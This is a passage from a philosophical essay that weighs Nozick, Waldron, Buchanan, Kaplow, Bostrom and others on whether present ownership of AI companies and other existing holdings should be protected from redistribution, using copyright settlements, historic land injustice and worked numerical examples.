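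These owners can still make much the same case as Chamberlain. Investors risked their money, engineers accepted shares as part of their pay, and subscribers pay because they prefer the product to the money. Under Nozick's theory, a translator who loses work to a language model has not suffered an injustice from its sale, any more than the baker has.

Nozick also discussed a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. He does patients no wrong, since without him they would have no drug. An AI company that built a model from its own ideas and lawfully bought chips could keep the model to itself on the same grounds. Nozick added that this reasoning would not protect a company that bought up the whole supply of something essential, because the proviso limits purchases as well as first claims. If one company acquired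 so much land and electricity that other people could no longer feed themselves, it could not defend this by showing that it had paid for everything.

Nozick's remarks on patents are less helpful to the owners. A patent harms people who would have come up with the invention independently, though not those who never would have. Nozick therefore suggested limiting patents to roughly the time that independent discovery would have taken. If rivals would have matched an AI company's method within a year, the company would get about a year of exclusive rights. In the earlier example of one AI company under two laws, a long legal monopoly raised its profits from $4 billion to $10 billion a year. Under Nozick's theory, the company has no claim to the extra $6 billion a year after the point when its rivals would have caught up.

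### Public research and subsidies

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski complains that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but can hardly get access to the systems that companies have built on them. This isn't unjust under Nozick's principles if the researchers published their results for anyone to use. Publishing an idea is like giving it away, and a giver can't take back a gift just because the recipient got rich from it. Google employees also gave away an idea in 2017 when they published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google's rivals built on it.

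Konwinski objects that a handful of companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. He wants a research commons with enough computing power to offer an alternative, and he makes no claim to the companies' property. Nozick's theory barely addresses this kind of power when people acquire it through fair trades. This is a serious gap, and Cohen made a similar point when he criticised entitlement theorists for neglecting the value people place on not being under someone else's command.

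Public money is more of a problem for Nozick's followers than for Konwinski. Governments used taxes to fund much university research, and Nozick thought most of those taxes violated people's rights. Nobody can pass on good title to money they had no right to take. A strict libertarian should therefore have some doubts about any fortune that grew out of public research, though it would be very hard to work out what any one taxpayer had lost.

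The theory also separates two kinds of government support that economists often treat alike. Nozick would say that a data centre owner who pays $21 million less tax because of a special deduction has kept her own money, but that if the government sends her a cheque for $21 million, she has received other people's money. Murphy and Nagel would see no difference in principle, since they deny that the untaxed income was ever fully hers. An owner who uses Nozick's argument to defend her tax breaks also has to accept that she should give up her grants.

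### Training data

AI companies trained their models on vast numbers of books, articles, pictures and programs, mostly without asking the people who made them. Whether this was unjust under Nozick's theory depends on what those people own. An author owns her printed copies, but copying the text doesn't take them from her. The copying was unjust to her only if she also has a right to control what others do with the text.

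Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, explains why this right is hard to define. Some writers argue that models encode statistical patterns rather than copies of their training data. Human artists also routinely learn from other people's work without permission. A right that stopped companies from training on a novel might also stop other novelists from learning from it.

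James McIntyre, to whom Bozenhard is replying, suggests two ways to avoid this problem. The first is that creators may have strong rights, like a patent holder's, which normally give way to other people's freedom of thought. An AI model has no such freedom to protect, so the rights would hold against training. McIntyre himself doubts that creators have rights this strong. He has more confidence in a comparison with art galleries, which may ban photography on their premises. He argues that a website's owner may similarly admit human readers and keep out programs that gather training data.

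Nozick could easily accept the gallery argument, because it assumes only that owners control their property and can set conditions on who enters. Bozenhard objects that the argument protects website owners more than creators, most of whom have little bargaining power. Meta, for example, has trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and an artist who leaves Instagram loses much of her audience. Unequal bargaining power wouldn't trouble Nozick, provided the artist had agreed to the terms. But it is harder to say that someone who posted a drawing in 2007 agreed to its use in a kind of product that did not yet exist.

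Bozenhard bases his own proposal on what he calls inspirational responsibility. Human artists can answer for how they use other people's work and be praised or blamed for it, but an AI model can't answer for anything. He considers the reply that the model's developers can answer for it, and suggests that responsibility may then be spread too widely. That objection seems wrong when a company's managers decided to download a particular collection of books. He also doesn't say what property right would follow from his idea, and without one there is no injustice under Nozick's theory.

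For Nozick, someone who accepts a conditional gift and ignores the condition has not received the thing justly. Many programmers attach such a condition to their code by publishing it under "copyleft" licences, which let anyone use it if they release what they build from it on the same terms. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that would extend these obligations to AI models trained on the code. But a new licence applies only to code that programmers release under it. For older code, the obligations depend on whether a model counts as something built from the code, and existing licences mostly did not mention AI.

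### What a settlement repairs

American courts have judged how companies got their copies separately from how they used them. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission from the copyright owners. He ruled the same for scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies the company had downloaded to build a permanent library. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

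Two days after Alsup's ruling in June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, because the writers who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Nozick couldn't give this reason, because he did not count losses from competition.

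The $1.5 billion settlement was about 0.8% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at the time. Whether it was enough under Nozick's principle of rectification depends on what would have happened without the piracy. If Anthropic had bought seven million copies at $20 each, it would have spent $140 million, and authors would have received a small part of that. On this comparison, the settlement more than repaired the wrong. But buying and scanning books takes time, and Anthropic might have lost some investors and customers to a rival during a delay of a few months. A payment based only on the price of the books would not account for any advantage Anthropic gained by avoiding that delay.

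The calculation changes if authors had a right to refuse training. Some would have refused and others would have held out for a high price, so the company might have had a much worse model or none. Its owners would owe far more than the price of some books. Alsup's ruling settles what American copyright law required in that case, but Nozick was writing about moral rights, so a defender of the authors could accept the ruling and still think the company had wronged them.

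The settlement also covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. Nozick's principle has no such limit, and it would apply equally to the people who wrote billions of web pages, most of whom nobody will ever identify. If using their work without consent was unjust, this is the kind of case for which he suggested rules of thumb. A payment to the public at large might then come closer to repairing the wrong than payments to the few hundred thousand authors who could prove a claim. Senator Sanders could defend a public stake in AI companies this way without rejecting Nozick's theory, but he would first have to show that the people who wrote those pages had a right to refuse, and then explain why half the stock was the right amount.

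## Settled expectations and the fading of old injustices

Many people have planned their lives around holdings with a doubtful history. If a family bought a house in good faith and a court evicts them because someone forged a deed in 1890, they suffer, whatever Nozick's principle of rectification implies about the title. Many defenders of existing holdings base their case on this kind of harm rather than on how the holdings were acquired. Hale's argument doesn't refute them, because they can agree that the state made the rules and add that it should therefore be careful about changing them.

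### Hume, Bentham and Sidgwick on expectations

In *Of the rules, which determine property*, David Hume imagines people forming a new society who have to decide who gets what. He thinks they would let everyone keep what he already has. Giving each thing to whoever could use it best would cause the quarrels they want to end, since the same thing may suit several people and each will judge his own case generously. Letting people keep what they have is easier to accept, because they grow fond of things they have long used and can easily do without things they never had. In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume admits that this rule often matches people and possessions badly, but people can trade afterwards.

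Hume applied this rule only to the founding of a society. If people went on following it, he wrote, "every injustice wou'd be authoriz'd and rewarded", because nobody would have to give anything back. Established societies need other rules, including prescription, which gives title to a long-term possessor when the original title has become obscure. His argument therefore supports old holdings much better than recent ones, and it would do little for a company that downloaded a library of pirated books five years ago and still has the records.

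Jeremy Bentham, like Hale, thought law creates property. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he wrote that a savage who has killed a deer can hope to keep it only while he guards it and is stronger than his rivals. Law turns that hope into an expectation secure enough to plan around, and disappointing it causes a pain of its own. Bentham used the same idea to find reforms that would hurt nobody. In *Supply without Burthen* (1795), he proposed that the state take the estates of people who died without close relatives, since a distant cousin who had never expected the money would not miss it. By this reasoning, the best time to change a rule is before anyone relies on it, so concern for expectations can be a reason to act early.

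Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that justice includes meeting normal expectations, which people form from custom even without a promise. He also saw that some of these expectations have much more force than others. Suppose a customer stops buying from a tradesman because the tradesman has become a Quaker. Sidgwick thought that people would hardly call this unjust if the customer was poor, but that many would call it persecution if a rich landowner did it to a poor neighbour. The tradesman expected to keep the customer in both cases, so the expectation alone can't explain the difference. For the same reason, owners who say only that they expected to keep their wealth haven't shown that losing it would be unjust.

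### Waldron's waterholes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) that a holding acquired unjustly can later become just.

Waldron had his own country, New Zealand, in mind. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) recounts how the British Crown bought most of the South Island, about 34 million acres, from the Maori tribe Ngai Tahu for just over £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. The tribe kept only 35,000 acres.

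Waldron accepts that this history involved injustice, but his 1992 article gave three reasons to doubt that descendants of the dispossessed should now get the land back. First, nobody knows what the original owners would have done with it, and a guess about what they would have chosen lacks the authority of a real choice. Second, the descendants' claim may have faded. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's idea that an owner's land can become "in effect a part of her life", but people whose families lost land generations ago have had to build their lives around other things.

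The third reason is supersession, the thesis that changed circumstances can make a holding just even if it began unjustly. In Waldron's example, several groups, including F and G, live on a dry plain, and each has its own waterhole and enough water.

1. One year, every waterhole in the east dries up except G's. G acquired its waterhole fairly and could previously keep F out, but now it has to share.
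2. Suppose instead that F, out of greed, forces its way to G's waterhole while water is still plentiful, and keeps its own to itself. This is unjust. Then the other waterholes in the east dry up. F now has a right to share G's water, so the same arrangement that was unjust a year ago is what justice requires.
3. In the last version, F could have reached other waterholes in the west if it had stayed at home. But it has settled beside G, and its infant children would die on the journey. They need the water because of their parents' wrongdoing, but they did nothing wrong themselves.

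Anyone who accepts that a drought can limit a fair title will find it hard to deny that it can also change what people owe each other after an unfair seizure. Nozick's own proviso places much the same limit on the fair title of someone who owns the last working water hole.

The example shows less about real countries. Patton's *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* argues that it establishes only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and doubts that colonisation in Australia clearly meets the conditions. In New Zealand, Waldron points to a population about twenty times as large as in 1840, most of whom could not go anywhere else. But F's thirst gives it a right to share the water, not to keep G from drinking. Similarly, the needs of today's New Zealanders explain why most of them may stay, but can't by themselves justify a division that left Ngai Tahu with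 about a thousandth of the land.

Supersession is an awkward defence of existing wealth, because Waldron thinks people who find themselves side by side should share resources justly, as though they were a new community. If Ngai Tahu can't recover the whole South Island because other people now need it, a rich landowner can't refuse to share merely because his family has held the land since 1850.

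### Settlements, refugees and the reward for stalling

In a 2004 paper, Waldron applied the thesis to an ongoing dispute. He assumed that Israel's settlements in the territories it occupied in 1967 were unjust, and asked whether they could later become just. He did not rule this out, but he found little sign of the necessary changes. The settlers live within a day's walk of a state that would take them in, whereas New Zealanders of European descent have no other country that would.

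Waldron also asked whether Palestinian refugees still had a right to return to the places they were driven from in 1948. Their attachment might have faded as they made lives elsewhere, and many Israelis feared that a mass return would end Israel's character as a Jewish state. Waldron noted that most modern states contain several peoples, but also that Jews had good historical reasons to want a secure homeland. He left the question open. Meyer (2004) replied that the supersession thesis has little practical significance for the refugees' right of return.

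The usual objection to the supersession thesis is that it rewards wrongdoers for stalling, because F has a reason to seize the waterhole and hold it until circumstances change. Waldron answers that the passage of time changes nothing by itself, and that people must stop an unjust seizure now even if it might become just later. The possibility of supersession makes stopping it more urgent, because the victims know they could lose their claim.

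A critic could still want everyone to publicly deny the thesis to discourage future seizures. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter criminals. Once the drought comes, F's children have a right to water, and driving them away to deter other groups would be another injustice.

This argument is convincing when children are thirsty, but less so when people have only made money while they stalled. G can let F's children drink and still charge F for the years when F took water it didn't need. A court can likewise let a company keep operating while it decides how much the company owes.

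Waldron also thinks the law can make an injustice harder to undo. He quotes Bentham, who wrote that "hardship depends upon disappointment; disappointment upon expectation" and that expectation depends on the known law. If a government wrongly supports an unjust possession, people come to rely on that support, and withdrawing it may eventually become wrong. If a legislature postpones a decision for twenty years and then refuses to act because people have relied on the old rule, the reliance it cites is an effect of its own delay.

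### What the victims can still claim

Simmons's *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* gives a limited defence of historical theories of property, arguing that changed circumstances can shrink a historical right without extinguishing it. If a drought dries up F's waterhole, G's right to the whole of its own waterhole shrinks to a right to a fair share of it. This share still comes from that particular waterhole, so F can't satisfy G by offering it an equal amount of water somewhere else. This seems a better account of the drought's effect than saying that G's title disappears. It also explains why F might have to leave if its own waterhole filled up again.

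Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes restitution, which is giving back what was taken, from reparation, which is making amends for an injury. As Lambrecht (2025) explains in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, someone who steals a bicycle and keeps it for a month owes the owner the bicycle and her bus fares. If he destroys it, he can't return it, but he still owes her money and an apology. So even if settlers' descendants are entitled to keep the land, the dispossessed may have a claim to payment for its use.

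Lambrecht agrees that some claims to redress survive, but thinks Harrison gives them the wrong basis. Harrison requires an injury, which philosophers usually define as being worse off than one would have been without the injustice. A woman born in 1990 may have no such baseline, because without the land seizures of the 1850s her great-grandparents would probably never have met and she would not have been born. Lambrecht therefore bases the claim on the wrong itself. For example, a man who secretly sleeps in a stranger's bed while she is away wrongs her even if she never finds out and loses nothing. This avoids the baseline problem, but the woman born in 1990 still has to show that someone wronged her and not only her ancestors. She might point to later governments that refused to make amends during her lifetime.

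Waldron has since conceded a good deal. In *Supersession*, his 2022 reply to critics, he treats supersession as a matter of degree. He says that supersession can end a claim for the return of land but can't cancel compensation for the original wrong, and that unpaid compensation may grow like a debt. If it does, a wrongdoer gains much less by stalling. At 3% a year, $1,000 left unpaid since 1856 would come to about $152,000 in 2026.

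### Which expectations are legitimate

Some expectations, such as a burglar's expectation that locks will stay weak, give no grounds for objecting to a change. Alexander Brown argues in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* (2017) that, roughly, people's expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if the agency is responsible for their having it. The English Court of Appeal reasoned in a similar way in *Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had promised severely disabled patients that a particular house would be their home for life, and the court did not let the authority close it to save money.

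In *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, Loewe thinks Waldron pays too little attention to such expectations. Citizens have lived for generations under land titles that the state confirmed, and Loewe argues that any decision about returning territory must take this into account. But the state can be responsible for expectations on both sides. In the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the Crown assured Maori chiefs that it would protect their people's property. By Brown's test, Maori therefore had a legitimate expectation too, and the Crown disappointed it first.

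Brown's test works less well for changes in legislation, because legislatures rarely promise to leave a law alone and everyone knows that they may change it. Fergus Green, in *Legal Transitions without Legitimate Expectations* (2020), argues that legislators should decide what they owe people who lose from a change in the law without appealing to legitimate expectations. Suppose a country closes its coal mines. A miner and a shareholder may have been equally confident that the mines would stay open. But the shareholder can own shares in many other companies, while the miner may lose his trade and have to leave his town. The miner has a stronger claim to help because the change does more damage to his life.

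### Kaplow on compensation

Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist, argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments should generally not compensate people when rules change. Investors already bear the risk that customers will lose interest or that a rival will invent something better, and Kaplow saw no good reason to treat the risk of a new law differently. If the government promises to cover losses from new laws, investors will ignore the chance that their project will turn out to be harmful.

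Suppose a chemical plant costs $100 million. If the chemical proves safe, the plant will bring in $130 million, but if it proves dangerous, the government will ban it and the owner will recover only $40 million. With a 50% chance of each, the plant is worth $85 million on average, so nobody should build it. But if the government promises to pay the owner $90 million after a ban, the owner receives $130 million either way and builds the plant, which means taxpayers have encouraged a bad investment.

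The same reasoning counts against grandfathering, which exempts existing owners from a new rule. An investor who expects an exemption has little reason to consider whether the rule is coming.

Kaplow's argument works best for large investors, who can spread their money over many projects or buy insurance. A family can't easily spread the value of its home across several towns. The argument also depends on new laws being mostly improvements. A legislature that never has to pay for the losses it causes may change rules carelessly or target a group that few voters care about, and a duty to compensate would discourage both. These are reasons to protect some people from some changes, but they don't justify a general right to keep whatever the old rule provided.

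### How delay creates new claimants

The economist Gordon Tullock described a problem for reformers in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), using New York taxis as his main example. The city limits the number of taxis by requiring each to have a licence called a medallion. A medallion cost $10 in 1937, but the limit made medallions valuable, and the first owners kept the gain when they sold. Later owners paid the full market price, so they earned only an ordinary return. Abolishing the limit would wipe out their savings, while keeping it leaves passengers with fewer taxis and higher fares. By 2014 medallions sold for more than $1 million, and many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy theirs. Ride-hailing companies then took many of the customers, and within a few years the price had fallen below $200,000.

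Taxes on company profits can cause the same problem. Suppose a founder owns a share that yields 100 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, it sells for 2,000. A permanent 40% tax cuts the yield to 60 and the value to 1,200, so someone loses 800. Who bears the loss depends on when buyers learn of the tax. The table assumes that buyers care only about their average return.

| What buyers know at the sale | Price | Founder | Buyer |
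|---|---|---|---|
| The tax will apply. | 1,200 | Loses 800 | Loses nothing |
| There is a 50% chance of the tax, which later passes. | 1,600 | Loses 400 | Loses 400 |
| There is a 50% chance of the tax, which later fails. | 1,600 | Loses 400 | Gains 400 |
| Nobody expects the tax, which later passes. | 2,000 | Loses nothing | Loses 800 |

In the last row, the founder made the windfall and keeps it. The legislature can't help the buyer much without giving up its revenue, because the tax will raise 40 a year, worth 800 today, and full compensation would also cost 800. The legislature could have taxed the founder's gain when she sold, but it needed a law in place by then unless it was willing to tax her retroactively.

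Suppose founders hold 100 shares like this one and sell a fifth of their remaining shares each year, and nobody expects a tax. If the legislature takes five years to decide, buyers will own about 67 of the shares by then. Some of these buyers may be pension funds for nurses and teachers. Opponents of the tax could then truthfully say that two-thirds of the cost would fall on people who never received a windfall, although none of it would have when the debate began. The founders gain from the delay even if the tax eventually passes.

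### Whether notice removes the claim

Judging from the table, early notice seems to help. A buyer who paid 1,600 got a discount of 400 for taking a known risk, so she has a weak complaint if the tax passes. Notice also makes the founder bear part of the expected cost before the legislature decides. Kaplow's general policy has a similar effect, because buyers who know the government won't compensate them will pay less for anything a new law might affect.

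A vague or unlikely threat does much less to weaken a buyer's claim. Investors who bought AI stock after Senator Sanders announced his plan to take half of it could have known about the plan. But if they gave it a 2% chance of passing, a share worth 100 would have fallen only to 99. If the bill then passed, a buyer would be left with stock worth 50 and a loss of 49. Telling that buyer they were warned is a weak answer, because the threat had lowered the price by only 1. People may also reasonably stop taking a tax seriously if a legislature has discussed it every year for twenty years and never passed it.

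Advance notice also can't justify a rule that is wrong in itself. If a government announces that it will confiscate the homes of a religious minority in 2030, the prices of those homes will drop at once, and anyone who then buys one will have received fair warning. But the warning doesn't weaken the minority's complaint, and its members will already have lost much of what their homes were worth.

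Even a fair warning gives people time to get around the rule. Companies may hurry to build before a deadline, especially if they expect a grandfather clause like those in some AI laws. Lawmakers can reduce this rush by setting the date from which a later rule will apply. Many American states have a similar device in property law. Someone who sues over a piece of land can record a notice of the lawsuit, and anyone who buys the land afterwards is bound by the result, so the defendant can't defeat the claim by selling to an innocent buyer while the case is pending.

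The town council could do the same with its reservoir by announcing, when it adjourns until spring, that it won't compensate anyone for a pump bought after that night. The farm could still buy a second pump and use it during the delay, but it could not later cite the cost as a reason to keep the extra water. Its claim for the first pump would be unaffected because it bought that one before the warning.

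## Whether any other baseline is better than the status quo

Someone can accept all these criticisms of existing holdings and still want to use those holdings as the baseline for measuring gains and losses. Every other baseline is open to dispute too, and people at least know what the existing one is. James Buchanan gave this argument its best-known form in *The Limits of Liberty* (Buchanan 1975). "We start from here, from where we are," he wrote in the preface, and not from a world with a different history.

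### Buchanan on starting from here

Buchanan gives his reasons in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the book's fifth chapter. People can imagine many better sets of rights, but only one set exists, and police and courts could enforce no other today. Anyone who wants to impose a different set must also say who may impose it. Buchanan could find no person or body with a right to rearrange everyone's property without their agreement, and he did not think a majority vote created such a right. He concluded that basic rights should change only if the people who hold them agree.

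He denied that he was defending existing rights on their merits, since almost anyone would prefer some other arrangement. He also thought that owners would sometimes agree to give something up. In his example, A and B begin in anarchy, where they raid each other and A ends up with 10 units of goods and B with 2. They agree to disarm, and each gains 5 units, so A has 15 and B has 7. Years later, A comes to believe that B is now just as strong, and that fighting again would leave them with 6 each. A may then offer B a new division of 13 and 9, because giving up 2 units is better than risking the loss of 9.

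Buchanan expected people with large fortunes, especially inherited ones, to support such changes more readily than people whose wealth comes from their own abilities. An heir might keep very little if everyone had to bargain again from scratch, while an able person would still have her abilities.

But B gets the 2 extra units only because B has become more dangerous. If B had grown weaker, A would have had no reason to offer anything, however badly A had behaved. Buchanan acknowledged that owners who control the government may feel safe enough to refuse any change, and warned that this could end in disorder or revolution.

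In a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2013), Peter Boettke defends Buchanan by saying that Buchanan gave the status quo no normative weight. Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, similarly separates two questions that people often confuse: whether reform has to begin from the status quo, and whether the status quo is any good. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't justify Buchanan's rule. A traveller in Leeds has to begin her journey there, whatever she thinks of the town, but it doesn't follow that anyone owes her compensation for leaving. Buchanan's rule does require B to make any change worth A's while, and A will measure the change from 15.

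### Abolition and the slaveowner's consent

Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, applies Buchanan's rule to slavery. Buchanan thought slavery plainly unfair, but he analysed it as a kind of bargain in which the weaker person accepts servitude to avoid death. This bargain gives the master rights, and if nobody may change those rights without the master's agreement, abolition requires the consent of slaveowners. Buchanan never discussed this implication, but Meadowcroft and several other critics think it follows from his rule.

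The philosopher David Gauthier, who also based his theory on agreement, pointed out that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan replied in 1988 that an arrangement is coercive only compared with some feasible alternative. He argued that if a master is strong enough to capture someone, that person has no independent life to use as a comparison. This argument lets the master set the baseline, because only the master's actions deprive the slave of an alternative.

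Britain's 1833 abolition law gave slaveowners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Meadowcroft notes that the payment arguably avoided a conflict like the American Civil War, which would be a good reason to make it. But Britain measured the owners' loss against their existing legal rights. If the baseline is the life enslaved people would have had in freedom, the owners owed compensation and should not have received any.

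Meadowcroft would repair Buchanan's theory by adding a right of exit, so that no bargain could bind anyone held in it by force. That deals with slavery, but it helps B less, because B may be free to leave A and still have nowhere to go.

### Four ways to divide 22 units

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed removing the effects of coercion before people bargain. He adapted Nozick's proviso into a rule that, roughly, nobody may improve their position by making someone else worse off.

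Buchanan doesn't say why B had only 2 units in anarchy. Suppose A would have grown 8 units and B 6 if they had left each other alone, but A stole 3 units from B and each of them used up 1 on fighting. That leaves A with 10 and B with 2. Under Gauthier's approach, they should bargain from 8 and 6. By cooperating, they produce 22 units, 8 more than they would have produced separately. If they split this gain equally, A gets 12 and B gets 10.

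Equal division gives each of them 11. A full theory of justice may consider factors that both of these baselines leave out. For example, suppose B has an illness that costs 3 units a year to treat. A theory that aims at equal welfare might set aside 3 units for the treatment and divide the other 19 equally, so A would get 9.5 and B 12.5.

| Baseline | A | B | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
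| Existing holdings | 15 | 7 | Reform has to respect the only rights that exist. | A keeps what A gained by raiding. |
| Equal division | 11 | 11 | Nobody has a prior claim to more than anyone else. | It ignores work and need. |
| Gauthier's baseline | 12 | 10 | People can tell what each would have had without coercion. | For most old wealth, nobody knows. |
| Equal welfare, one full theory of justice | 9.5 | 12.5 | Justice requires people to be equally well off. | Other theories of justice give other answers. |

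Equal division looks simplest, but someone has to decide who gets a share. If the council counted households instead of the four parties at the reservoir, the housing estate might get most of the water.

Gauthier's baseline depends on a guess about a history that never happened, a problem it shares with Nozick's principle of rectification. It also leaves in place any advantage that doesn't come from coercion. If A would have grown 8 units and B only 6 because A happened to have better soil, A keeps the benefit.

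A full theory of justice can take account of soil, illness and past raids together, but people disagree about such theories even more than about baselines. A utilitarian would ask how much good each extra unit would do, while a follower of Nozick would first ask what A had stolen. Someone who knew which theory was right would hardly need a baseline, because she could compare any proposal directly with what justice requires.

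These problems don't make the existing division as good as the others. In this example, all three alternatives give B at least 10 units, so people who can't agree on 10, 11 or 12.5 can still agree that 7 is too few. This agreement depends on the facts. If A had never raided B and had more only because A worked twice as long, Gauthier's baseline might favour A while equal division would favour B, and the dispute about baselines would then be a good reason for caution.

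### Reasons to keep what exists

People can also defend an existing arrangement because changing it may cost too much, without claiming that it is a fair baseline. If moving 3 units from A to B uses up 2 of them in surveys and lawsuits, B gains only 1. But such costs are often paid only once, while the benefits may return every year. If B gained 3 units a year, a single cost of 2 would be a poor reason to refuse the change or delay it.

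Old institutions may also contain knowledge that nobody can fully state, as Edmund Burke and later Friedrich Hayek argued. A reformer might repeal the town's bylaw restricting river water to land along the bank because it seems arbitrary, then discover that it had stopped landowners from piping the river away to distant buyers. This possibility is a good reason to try a reform on a small scale first, but a weaker reason to preserve the ownership of AI companies, which has been tested for only a few years. Even Buchanan, who wanted reform to begin from existing institutions, wrote that those that survive need not be the best for the people who live under them.

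G. A. Cohen, the socialist who criticised Nozick's proviso, defended another kind of conservatism in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". He thought people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. A village might rightly refuse to exchange its old church for a slightly finer one. Cohen did not extend this to injustice, which has no value to conserve. His argument might protect an old orchard on the farm, but not the farm's 60 units of water. It applies even less to a shareholder's shares, which she would usually be happy to exchange for others worth 10% more.

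### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Sometimes people prefer an existing arrangement only because it exists. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave students questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. In one, some students read that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among four investments. Others read that he had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. More students chose an investment when they already held it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial status quo bias in university staff's own choices of health plans and retirement programmes.

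In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of these scenarios in two experiments with 311 and 316 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in three of the four, including one about how to divide a budget.

Outside the laboratory, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) surveyed two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service. They offered both groups a choice of reliability levels at different prices. About 60% of the customers with more reliable service and about 58% of the others preferred to keep the service they had. Only about 6% of each group wanted roughly what the other had.

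These results don't show that everyone who opposes redistribution is biased, since A has an obvious interest in keeping 15 units. The bias matters more among voters and officials who have nothing at stake, or who would gain from a change and still oppose it. Even then, some of their reluctance may be reasonable, because people often mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it.

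Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in "The Reversal Test" (2006). If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would also be bad, she needs to explain why the present amount is about right. If she can't, she may be favouring it because it is the present amount.

Suppose a voter opposes both raising the US corporate tax rate from 21% to 30% and cutting it to 12%. She might have evidence that a higher rate would drive away investment and a lower one would leave public services underfunded. But the rate was 35% until 2018. If she would have opposed any move away from 35% then, and nothing relevant has changed since, she probably isn't relying on such evidence. The test can't detect bias in someone who opposes 30% and would welcome 12%, because that person wants lower taxes.

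The voter might reply that any change would upset companies' plans. Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, addresses this reply. Suppose a court ruling is about to open a loophole that would cut the effective rate to 12%, and Congress adds a surcharge of 9 percentage points to keep it at 21%. The voter approves. Years later, another court closes the loophole, so the rate will rise to 30% unless Congress repeals the surcharge. If she still thinks 30% is too high, she should favour repeal. If she now wants to leave the surcharge alone, she has accepted the rate she once opposed, and avoiding disruption can't be her whole reason, because her choice lets the rate rise.

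Neither test identifies the best rate. A rate can also be a compromise between parties that would fight if either tried to change it, and avoiding that fight is a good reason to keep the rate even if both parties think it is wrong.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

Bostrom has since proposed a plan for AI that, like Buchanan's, builds on existing ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) would leave the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, to one or more companies. They would operate under government regulation and have stronger internal governance than ordinary companies. People and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them, ideally through laws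 and treaties.

Bostrom writes that the status quo "already roughly approximates this model". In June 2025, investors could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta on the stock market, and he thought large institutions from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants governments to move closer to the model, or at least resist proposals such as nationalisation that would move them further away. He trusts property law more than an untested institution designed for AGI. He also thinks that powerful people who own shares would help protect the arrangement, and that current AI companies might accept it.

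Bostrom argues that his model would spread ownership more equally than a US government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares in a national project and foreigners had none, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. That is slightly more equal, but equal shares for everyone on Earth would give a coefficient of 0. His estimate also covers stocks in general, whereas a few large holders own much of the leading AI companies.

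Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but replies that one must ask "compared to what?" A project run by the United Nations might include more people, but he doubts that the governments and investors who would have to pay for it would agree to it. This is a sensible way to choose among plans that might happen. But if a plan counts as realistic only when present owners will accept it, their power helps set the baseline, as A's did in Buchanan's example.

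The Gini comparison also leaves out how a company distributes votes. In one version of Bostrom's model, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000, and founders could receive some of the special shares. If founders held one special share for every 500 ordinary shares held by others, they would get about 0.2% of the profits and cast two-thirds of the votes. Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely.

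People without savings couldn't buy shares. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy some for them, and that ordinary taxes on AI profits would pay for public services. He also argues that AI might create so much wealth that one slightly generous owner could make everyone rich by giving away 0.1% of their fortune. That may be true, but poor people would then depend on the owner's generosity.

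The promises to investors are another problem, because someone who buys shares when a treaty rules out confiscatory taxes has a much stronger claim against a later tax than someone who bought after a warning. Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and expects that governance may have to change fundamentally once it arrives. But he says the model could shape the starting conditions for whatever follows. A legislature that adopted it to postpone deciding who should own AI would therefore already have decided much of that question.

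### Continuity with the present distribution

An earlier paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), gives present owners less support. It asks how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policies that people with different values already favour, and discusses two ways superintelligence could change the distribution of wealth and power. *Concentration* means that wealth or power becomes more unequal. *Permutation* means that the people who are rich or powerful afterwards are less likely to be those who were before.

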